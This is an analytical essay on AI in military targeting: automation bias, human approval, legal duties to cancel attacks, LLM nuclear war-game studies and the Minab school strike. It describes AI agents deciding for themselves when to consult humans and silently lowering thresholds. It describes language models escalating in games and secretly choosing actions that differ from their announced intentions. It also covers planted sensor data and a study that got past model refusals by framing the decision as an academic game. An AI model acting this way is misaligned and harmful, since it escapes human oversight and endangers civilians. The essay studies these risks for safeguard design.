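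Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, and her co-authors tested both errors on 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst and described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

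| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, skill and AI background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into a mistake, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain it, but concede that they can't prove it. The cadets also found the task easier. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to ignore advice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

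The 44 per cent in the last row probably overstates the cadets' distrust of the AI. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which makes about 520 rounds with advice. That is almost exactly the 516 in the table, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as rejecting correct advice.

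Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of rounds against 4.6). This is reasonable, and Kahn and colleagues treat it as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Well-trained officers may therefore give weight to a supplier's claim about testing, which makes a false claim more dangerous.

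Results from other experiments are mixed. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 135 people saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 per cent to 54.

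Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found that AI-style labels had no detectable effect on the decisions of 81 Australian officer cadets. The cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels over the objects, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers think the cadets trusted their own eyes, but a study of 81 people could have missed a small effect.

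*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the study closest to real targeting, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an actual decision-support system. Yahli Shereshevsky, one of its three researchers, summarises it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias.

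This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers defer to any machine, which Shereshevsky rightly says legal scholars often make without testing it. But willingness to approve a strike is different from the ability to spot a bad target, since someone who distrusts the software may refuse good and bad recommendations alike. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, explanations prompted more thoughtful evaluation. They could still make an officer comfortable with a wrong recommendation, and Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust.

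These studies disagree in large part because participants could check the advice in some and not in others. The Australian cadets could see the rifle or the camera. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, and the less confident they were, the more often they deferred to the advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers civilian research, found automation bias much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. An approver in a targeting cell is an expert, but she often can't see the evidence behind the summary.

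None of these experiments lasted for weeks. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 300 good recommendations in a row may treat the next one differently than a cadet who has just started using the software would.

### Approval by a trained commander

Many armed forces hold that final approval by a trained commander is enough. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Cooper's statement that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* describes a similar Israeli principle, which reserves the final decision on force for a military commander.

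Commanders have always worked from filtered information. A general in 1944 didn't inspect the aerial photographs himself, but we still regard his decisions as his own. A modern commander may also know things that aren't in any database, such as that ceasefire talks start tomorrow. She has authority over the people involved, and investigators know whom to question if the strike goes wrong. Software may even help her judgement by taking over routine work. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that people will spend more time on larger choices, including compliance with the law, but adds that this happens "in a perfect world".

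The West Point results partly support this position, since they suggest that future officers resist bad advice better than civilians do. But those cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Training can't help a commander notice a villager's report that never reached her. The comparison with the general in 1944 also depends on his staff, whom he could question and who worked at roughly his speed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that recommends targets, although such software already influences lethal decisions. Requiring a human to approve a strike therefore leaves most of the earlier choices unregulated.

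### Judgement exercised beforehand

Another view is that people can exercise their judgement earlier, through rules, testing and limits. A commander with 86 seconds at three in the morning is badly placed to make a moral decision. A group of officers, lawyers and regional specialists with a month to think could decide that the software must never propose a large bomb near a clinic, or nominate a person on phone data alone. The same rules would apply to the first target and the thousandth. Outsiders could inspect them, and testers could check whether the software follows them. Ships already rely on such rules to defend against incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to respond.

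Decisions made in advance fail when the situation differs from the one people planned for. The Patriot crews had rules, training and a tested system, all suited to a war with many enemy missiles, but they were operating among many friendly aircraft. A rule about clinics also depends on somebody knowing that a clinic has opened. Deciding in advance works best when the range of likely situations is narrow, few civilians are present, and a person can suspend the rule as soon as it no longer fits.

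The two positions combine well. A force could set firm limits beforehand and reserve the commander's time for doubtful cases. She would then review perhaps 50 files a day properly instead of 500 badly, but the limits would have to be good enough to separate the doubtful cases from the rest.

### Davidovic's argument about agents

Davidovic thinks neither approach works when LLM agents merge the data and manage the battle. She accepts that human control can reduce some risks of simpler tools, such as object-recognition software. Her objection concerns agents that choose their own steps towards a goal.

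People give several reasons for wanting a human in the kill chain, including safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. She argues that all of them require, at least, that human judgement be part of the explanation of what happened. If someone asks why the force struck this vehicle and not that one, an honest answer has to mention what a person thought. Merging data and analysing intelligence largely determine that answer, and an agent that does both takes over work that used to belong to people.

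Older software paused for human input at points that programmers had fixed, but an AI agent can determine when to request it. If the agent's stored records show that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a launcher last week, it might accept a lower confidence score this time without alerting anyone.

The agent also interprets for itself what the commander's order requires. Even a written instruction to consult a human in cases of doubt may leave the agent to decide what counts as doubt. Its memory makes these decisions harder to follow, because something it recorded earlier may lead it to treat two situations differently even though they look identical to an observer. The observer can't easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

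Davidovic answers three objections. The first is that developers and testers exercised judgement before anyone used the agent. She agrees that people needn't decide every step, but replies that their intentions can be too remote to explain a particular strike, because the agent keeps revising its plan. She doesn't settle how remote is too remote, which she acknowledges is one of the central questions in the debate.

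The second objection is that people can supervise the agent as it works. She takes this objection seriously, but replies that an agent takes too many steps for anyone to follow in real time, so a second AI would have to monitor the first. The human would then be judging whether the second AI worked properly, which requires different training from judging whether the vehicle is a launcher.

She answers the third objection, that a person still makes the final decision, by comparing the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

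This example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a signature is enough. But the police officer is human, so the problem is older than AI. If filtered evidence removes the prosecutor's judgement, it would seem to remove the judgement of every commander with an intelligence staff too. Davidovic could reply that some human's judgement still explains the result in the police case, whereas with an AI agent the only explanation may be a program. That reply saves her argument, but it shifts the focus from the approver to whether anyone in the chain made the judgement that mattered.

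Davidovic's standard is also easier to meet than her conclusion suggests, because it requires only that human judgement be part of the explanation. A commander might restrict an agent to vehicles that radar has detected firing in the past ten minutes, with ordinary code enforcing the limit so that the model can't reinterpret it. If the force then strikes such a vehicle, the commander's rule explains a large part of the result. If the commander instead tells the agent to "find whatever threatens us in this valley", that order explains very little. Davidovic's argument is therefore strong for open-ended tasks but weaker for tightly limited ones. She recommends such fixed components herself, which suggests that she sees some room for them.

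People can supervise an agent by checking samples of its work rather than following every step. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 files and leaves an important fact out of 20. A team that fully re-examines 50 files at random has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20, enough to raise the alarm. On average, though, it would find only one, and the other 19 would still go to the approver. Sampling can therefore help a force detect an unreliable agent, but it does little to protect the people in the files it misses.

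Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. Davidovic's criticism, for example, does not apply to a program that only draws boxes around vehicles, and showing that officers supervise such a program well does not answer it.

She considers a ban on these uses unrealistic and recommends better testing, safeguards that an LLM can't reinterpret, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the result. She also advises policymakers not to rely on human approval where it can't be effective, because it would be "window dressing". That is sound advice about where to put effort, but a force in a hurry could use it to justify removing the approver. Even a rushed human may notice a playground in the photograph, so it would be safer to keep the approval step but stop counting it as the main safeguard.

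### What the law requires of a person

The treaties contain no general rule that a human must approve each strike. The phrases "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control" come from policy and diplomacy, and a government can tighten or relax its own policy without breaking international law.

The law places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and software can't take over their legal responsibility. The ICRC concludes that people must make the legal judgements and can't transfer them to a machine. The United States agrees that the duties fall on people, but argues that people can meet them partly through how they design, test and use a weapon.

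An investigator would therefore do better to ask who performed each duty than whether somebody approved the strike. If analysts spent an hour verifying the launcher and the commander had good reason to rely on them, her approval after 86 seconds may be lawful. If nobody verified it because everyone assumed the software had, her approval doesn't make up for that, however long she took. This partly supports the "judgement beforehand" position, because planners can do much of the verification and choose the weapon in advance.

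Proportionality is harder to settle early because the advantage from a strike and the number of people nearby can change by the hour. Someone with current information must be able to reassess it. The duty to cancel an attack also requires a person, or a mechanism people have set up, to respond to new facts. For parties to Additional Protocol I, Article 82 also requires legal advisers to be available to commanders when necessary. It doesn't require a lawyer with every operator, but a state that increases its targets tenfold without adding lawyers may find it hard to show that they were available.

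The freedom to refuse also has a legal basis in customary law, which requires combatants to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. This duty covers only obvious cases, so an approver who has honest doubts about the lorry needs her own force's rules to protect her if she refuses.

The law also permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany argue that armies have often spared such targets for moral or practical reasons, or because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Software that produces targets much faster weakens that last limit, so destruction could increase greatly even if every strike is lawful. An approver who checks only whether an attack is lawful fails to make one of her most important decisions, which is whether the attack is worth carrying out.

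They suggest stricter proportionality rules for strikes that use such software, such as presuming an attack is unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed level, or allowing civilian harm only in attacks on high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that stricter limits might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies determined to destroy a great deal would be much more restrained without the software. One way to find out would be to compare how many lawful targets a force declined to attack before and after it adopted the software.

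## When conditions change after approval

At 14:05 the commander approves the small munition against the launcher beside the clinic, and an aircraft is due to release it at 14:20. In those 15 minutes a minibus full of patients may arrive, the launcher may drive off, or an analyst may realise that the supposed launcher is a timber lorry. The commander based her judgement on the situation at 14:05, and the law requires people to keep checking that judgement for as long as anyone can still stop the weapon.

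### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Suspension is appropriate in the case of the minibus, because it will leave again, and cancellation in the case of the lorry.

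The duty to cancel an attack applies to the pilot and anyone else able to stop the strike, while the duties to verify targets and choose weapons apply only to those who plan or decide on the attack. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law describes it as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel an attack. A gun crew can't recall a shell it has fired, but it can hold the next one. Some cruise missiles accept new orders in flight, so the duty lasts almost until they hit.

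The duty can also arise when the military advantage disappears. If another unit destroys the launcher at 14:12, bombing the wreck gains nothing, so even a small risk to the clinic becomes excessive. News that the launcher has been destroyed therefore matters as much as news of the minibus.

The word "apparent" gives little excuse to a force that stops looking. Quéguiner (2006) writes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that if time passes between the decision and the attack, attackers must update their information to check that the target's nature hasn't changed. He doesn't think the treaty obliges an army to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but he says it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. A force that moves its drone elsewhere as soon as the commander clicks "approve" would struggle to meet that standard.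 If its own software had detected the minibus, it could also hardly claim that the minibus wasn't apparent.

### What the commander approved

A commander's click to approve an attack can mean several things. If she approved a target, the software may change the weapon and the time. If she approved a result, such as "no rockets from this valley after 14:30", the software might even attack a different target. If she approved only the exact plan on the screen, she has to approve every change of aircraft, and when she's busy she'll soon click through the changes without reading them.

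A better approval states its own limits:

| Part of the approval | Limit in this example (invented) | If the plan goes outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The vehicle that radar traced to the farm track, in view ever since | Return to the commander |
| Weapon | Small munition, same fuze, same direction of attack | Return to the commander |
| Time | 14:10 to 14:25 | The approval expires |
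| Area | Within 100 metres of the track | The approval expires |
| Expected harm | No more than 0.5 civilians | Return to the commander |
| Condition | A drone is watching the clinic road | Suspend until it is watching again |

Suppose the aircraft has a fault and the software swaps the weapon. If another aircraft carries the same munition with the same fuze and can attack from the same direction inside the time window, the commander has nothing new to judge. If the only replacement is the large bomb, which is expected to cause three casualties, the decision must go back to her.

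Swapping to a lighter munition can increase the total civilian harm expected, even if each shot is expected to harm fewer people. Suppose the lighter munition would harm 0.4 civilians per shot on average instead of 0.5, but its chance of destroying the launcher is 0.35 instead of 0.7. With the same drone and data link, the whole chain then succeeds 30 per cent of the time instead of 60. A force that keeps firing until the launcher is destroyed would need 3.3 attempts on average instead of 1.7, and would expect to harm 1.3 civilians instead of 0.8. This swap should therefore return to a person too.

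If the software delays the strike by an hour, the clinic may be fuller, the launcher may have fired its last rocket, and a cloud may have hidden it for ten minutes. The old approval doesn't cover these changes, so somebody has to verify the target and weigh the harm again. An approval to hit an isolated desert bunker could reasonably last all day, provided someone checks the site before release. If the strike only has to pause for two minutes while the minibus leaves, the software should hold fire without waiting for approval, because holding fire doesn't require any. It could then resume by itself if the commander has allowed that and every limit in the table still holds.

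A person should always approve a switch to a second target. The verification and the weighing of harm applied only to the first vehicle, and another launcher four kilometres away may be parked beside a school. Software that attacks the second launcher without further human approval is acting as an autonomous weapon system, even if the supplier calls it something else. Commanders should understand that they are authorising such an attack when they approve in advance any vehicle that radar has just detected firing.

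Second targets also tend to get the quickest checks. Quéguiner accepts that targets which appear suddenly need a faster analysis based on criteria set beforehand, but insists that it leave room for practical precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch, which reported that American estimates of civilian harm in the 2003 Iraq war usually worked fairly well for planned targets but much less well for emerging ones.

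Small changes can also add up. If the software may proceed whenever a change raises expected harm by no more than 10 per cent, five such changes in a row could raise it by as much as 61 per cent. The software should therefore compare each new plan with the one the commander approved, not with the previous revision.

### Software that revises the plan

Part of ACK, DARPA's kill-web project, was meant to handle this kind of change. BAE Systems built the Multi-domain Adaptive Request Service with Carnegie Mellon University and Uncharted Software. It reads incoming information to track how each planned task is going, then generates options for fitting new tasks into the plan. According to Seapower's *DARPA Selects BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning* (August 2021), the software updated a plan in real time during a live exercise and could insert each new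 target into a plan with hundreds of missions in "fractions of a second." DARPA then awarded BAE Systems $6.5 million to develop it further.

These are the company's own claims, and the announcement does not report how many revisions were sound or how many the operators accepted. It describes software that offers options, so a person presumably chose among them.

The speed is believable, but the harder problem is that a new task can disrupt missions already approved. To fit in a second launcher, the software may take the drone that was watching the clinic road. The asset list showed the drone only as a sensor with an hour of fuel left, but the commander had approved the first strike on condition that it stayed. If 20 new targets arrive in an hour and each one alters three existing missions, 60 missions change, an average of one a minute. A person can't reread the whole plan that often, so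 the software has to list the approvals whose conditions each revision breaks and suspend those strikes until someone has dealt with them.

### When the cancellation can't get through

At 14:16 the minibus arrives and the commander cancels. If the enemy is jamming the link, her order never reaches the aircraft. Her screen may look normal, because it can keep showing the last picture it received. The signs of a lost link are timestamps that stop advancing and missing acknowledgements. The screen should therefore show the age of every picture and distinguish a cancellation she has sent from one the aircraft has confirmed.

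*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes loading a mission's limits on area, period and classes of target into the machine before launch. The machine checks these limits on board, with or without a communications link, and its authority lapses when it reaches any of them. If someone revokes the mission while the link is down, the machine stops when contact returns. The proposed system has not been fielded, and the paper's worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains.

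Such limits only cap how long a machine can act on old information and can't detect a minibus, so they need to be tight where civilians come and go. Planners also have to decide what the machine does when it loses contact. A drone can circle or fly home, but a missile already in flight has to come down somewhere, so planners should pick an empty place for it in advance.

If strikes must stop whenever contact is lost, an enemy who learns of the rule will jam every link he can, which gives him an easy defence. A commander can reduce this problem by letting some strikes continue without contact, such as one on a missile battery on an uninhabited island, and requiring a live link for anything near a clinic, but she has to decide before launch which strikes may continue.

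### Planted data and shared errors

Deceiving an attacker is mostly lawful. Quéguiner gives the example of the decoys Yugoslavia set out during NATO's 1999 bombing. He thinks deception becomes unlawful if it leads the attacker to strike civilians or their property in the belief that they are military. British intelligence did something like this in the Second World War, when it controlled Germany's spies in Britain and its false reports led German aircraft to bomb populated districts as military targets. Some lawyers think this would now violate Additional Protocol I.

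A false report could work faster against automated replanning, because the software may redirect a strike before any analyst has read the report. Planted data usually conflicts with other readings. For example, a supposed launcher has a cold engine, or a ship's reported position jumps three kilometres in ten seconds. The best limit is a rule that no single source can change a target's recorded identity or location without confirmation from a different kind of sensor. Quéguiner writes that attackers who are in doubt must obtain more information before they launch.

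Blycha and colleagues would also have the system reject data whose origin or integrity it can't verify, and check the credentials of any machine that identifies itself as friendly. These checks would catch a forged message or an altered file, but not a wooden decoy launcher, because a real camera pointed at it sends an authentic picture.

An accidental error can do more damage than a planted one if enough chains depend on it. Suppose a map update places everything in the valley 200 metres too far east, and 24 strikes an hour use that map. If staff find the error after three hours, 72 strikes have relied on it. Staff might dismiss one bomb that lands 200 metres east of its target as bad luck, but three in a row are a sign of a shared error. If the force had examined the results of the first five strikes before releasing the rest, the error would have affected only five. That precaution takes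 time, and some launchers would escape. The software should also record which chains used which source, so that staff can suspend every chain that used a faulty source with one order.

### Pressure to strike first

Two opposing command systems can also draw their sides into a fight while both work as designed, unlike in the earlier failures, where something is broken or false. One side's software detects that an enemy radar has switched on and recommends destroying it before the chance passes. The other side's software detects the first side's aircraft turning towards the radar and recommends firing at them.

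Suppose the software on each side wrongly warns of an imminent attack on one day in a hundred. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false warning is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. That is tolerable if a person investigates each warning, but if either side has authorised an automatic response, a false warning could start a war.

The organisational symptoms are shorter review times, commanders granting more authority in advance, and rising alert levels on both sides although nobody has fired. Expiry times help little because they add to the time pressure. It would help more to reserve the decision on a first strike against a new opponent, or in a new area, for a named senior person, and to have the software offer options that make waiting safer, such as moving ships out of range.

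### War games with language models

Researchers have tested how language models behave under this sort of pressure, mostly in imaginary nuclear crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an influential early study in which five models ran countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

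In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and didn't tell the opponent that this was an accident.

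| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model (12 games against rivals and both sides of one against itself), so each appearance accounts for about seven percentage points. The middle column may also overstate actual use, because Payne counts every action at or above that level and some of the higher ones are threats. GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents two games. Payne's main text attributes both to the accident rule, which escalated drastic choices to full nuclear war, but some of his footnotes describe full nuclear war as the model's own choice.

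No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, even when it was losing. Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2, which reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its appearances in open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

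If the deadline effect is real, one of the safeguards above, putting an expiry time on approvals, could encourage last-minute strikes. A planning agent that treats expiry as failure might strike at 14:24 because its approval expires at 14:25. No published study has tested this in a targeting tool. A cautious designer would enforce the expiry with ordinary code outside the model and make sure the agent's goals don't penalise it for letting an approval lapse.

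The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, found much less nuclear use. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios, with the countries and wording varied to make 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the 76 escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

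The two studies conflict less than they seem. Payne counts whole games, which averaged nearly 16 turns, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 27 per cent of such games. That is still well below GPT-5.2's 64 per cent, so the opponent, the deadlines, the different menu of options or the way Payne counts must explain the rest of the gap.

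The results on consistency are more useful to anyone buying a planning tool. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

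### How much simulated crises can predict

Critics have good reason to doubt that any of these games describes a real command system. A model playing a president in a story has no staff or allies to consult and nothing to lose. Some of the games also reward the behaviour they measure. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and the only one with nuclear weapons wins outright by launching them. The study presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several of its nine models refused to answer when asked directly. Those refusals are arguably better evidence of how the models would respond to a real officer than their moves in the game.

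*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) objects that such experiments typically let models do anything, whereas real strategic simulations have set roles, limited actions and structured decision cycles. That objection doesn't fit Payne's game well, since it had set roles and a fixed menu of actions. Jensen and colleagues raise stronger objections to their own study. They had no human answers for comparison, and a single multiple-choice question leaves out conditional offers, talks with allies and requests for more information. When they reran a small sample with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. They also warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare models they tested. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise does not claim that models directly match real leaders or states.

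The criticism rules out treating these percentages as forecasts, such as a 2 per cent or 64 per cent chance that a planning assistant will recommend a nuclear strike. It applies less to the findings about instability, which don't depend on the crisis being realistic. If a model gives different answers to the same question, an officer has a reason to doubt its advice about launchers as well as about nuclear missiles. A force can test its own system for this fairly easily by running one approved strike through the tool many times, with and without an expiry time, and counting how often the tool changes the weapon, brings the strike forward or picks a new target.

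## Investigating strikes and assigning responsibility

The last step of the kill chain, which armed forces call battle damage assessment, usually produces the first official record of what an attack did, so investigators often start from that record. Developers may also use it to improve the targeting software.

### What damage assessment measures

American staff assess damage in three phases. They first judge the physical damage, for example by comparing images of a roof before and after the strike. They then judge whether the target still works, since a launcher with a burnt cab may still be able to fire. The third phase covers the wider effect on the enemy. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report, staff use the first two phases to answer basic questions, such as whether the strike hit the intended target.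 In the third phase, analysts review all the available information, and they generally come from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Staff can complete the first two phases without asking whether they chose the right target. If the launcher was actually a timber lorry, they still record a success because the munition hit and destroyed the intended vehicle. If they record the driver at all, they may list him as one of the launcher's crew.

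Software could compare images of hundreds of sites a day, which would help a force that strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours. But an overhead camera can't show people under a collapsed roof, and if it is pointed at the target, it may miss someone injured in the next street. If the program then stores "no civilian casualties observed" as zero casualties, later users will mistake missing evidence for a finding that there were none.

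The mistake can then affect later targeting. Suppose a force carries out 200 strikes, 30 of them harm civilians, and the automated assessment detects only six of those. The force's records will then show civilian harm in 3 per cent of strikes instead of 15. If developers use the other 194 strikes as examples of good targets, about one in eight will be a strike that harmed civilians. The next version of the software will be more likely to nominate similar places, and the same assessment program will count most of those strikes as successes too. There appears to be no public account of this happening with a fielded system, but a reviewer should check for it wherever developers train software on past strikes.

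People can make the same error without software. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Officers thought they saw a second explosion and took it as proof that the car had carried a bomb. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publicly called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake about three weeks later, after journalists had established that the driver worked for an aid group. The assessors had assumed the target was right and interpreted the pictures to fit. A separate team that hasn't seen the target file, and that also uses hospital records and witnesses, would be less likely to make that assumption.

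### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while pupils were in class. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that show a wall appearing between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016.

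Accounts differ on the number of impacts and the time between them. Human Rights Watch (2026) found at least eight impacts across the base and school, while UN investigators counted seven. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the investigators found the first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor and the second, after a brief interval, struck the upper floor, where children had moved. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. The interval matters for the duty to cancel an attack, because nobody could have reacted within a few seconds, but in 40 minutes somebody might have seen what the first missile had hit.

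The most detailed casualty count comes from Minab's prosecutor, who put the dead at 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives his breakdown: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media have said 168, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026). In late November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional site relaying an article in The Atlantic, gave a figure of more than 170.

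Many of these figures come from Iranian officials, and the United States has not confirmed a toll. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the regime had verified the numbers, and asked why 65 boys were reported dead at a girls' school. The prosecutor's later list has more boys than girls, which suggests that the school also taught boys, though he too is an Iranian official. The two most detailed counts differ by only one death, so the best available figure is about 156 dead, at least 120 of them children.

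### What the investigations have found

The Reuters story *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, by Stewart and Ali, first reported that American investigators thought their own forces were likely responsible for the strike. Central Command, which had carried out the strike, then appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. He submitted his findings in April, according to the CNN report. Shalev reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

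The fullest account of the internal investigation is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on interviews with officials directly involved. They described a series of preventable failures:

- The military had classified the site as an IRGC facility years earlier and never corrected the record, although a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
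- An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database for targeting.
- The White House's demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets.
- Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

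The officials could not say whether such a review, which was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years, would have caught the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more serious allegation from CNN's sources that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Jerusalem Post gives the officers' alleged reason as "expediency".

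The first two phases of damage assessment took place within a week. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third, which the military almost always carries out after a notable strike. One source told CNN that the third phase could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a third-phase assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The first reason may be genuine, but sources also said Central Command had let only a few officers see what investigators learned, while other commanders were still attacking Iran. If so, the people choosing new targets could not learn from the mistake.

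In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to the Associated Press, the mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", so a missile had not gone astray. It also found no sign of military use at the school. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the findings are not binding. Shalev reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

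The two investigations may not describe the same mistake. Officials cited by Bloomberg blame an old classification of the site. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story, reports that the mission found American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, without properly verifying it. Both accounts could be true. A recent photograph might have exposed the outdated classification, but checking the intelligence would have required evidence of where the commander was. Even if he had been there, someone would have had to weigh killing him against the likely deaths of more than a hundred children.

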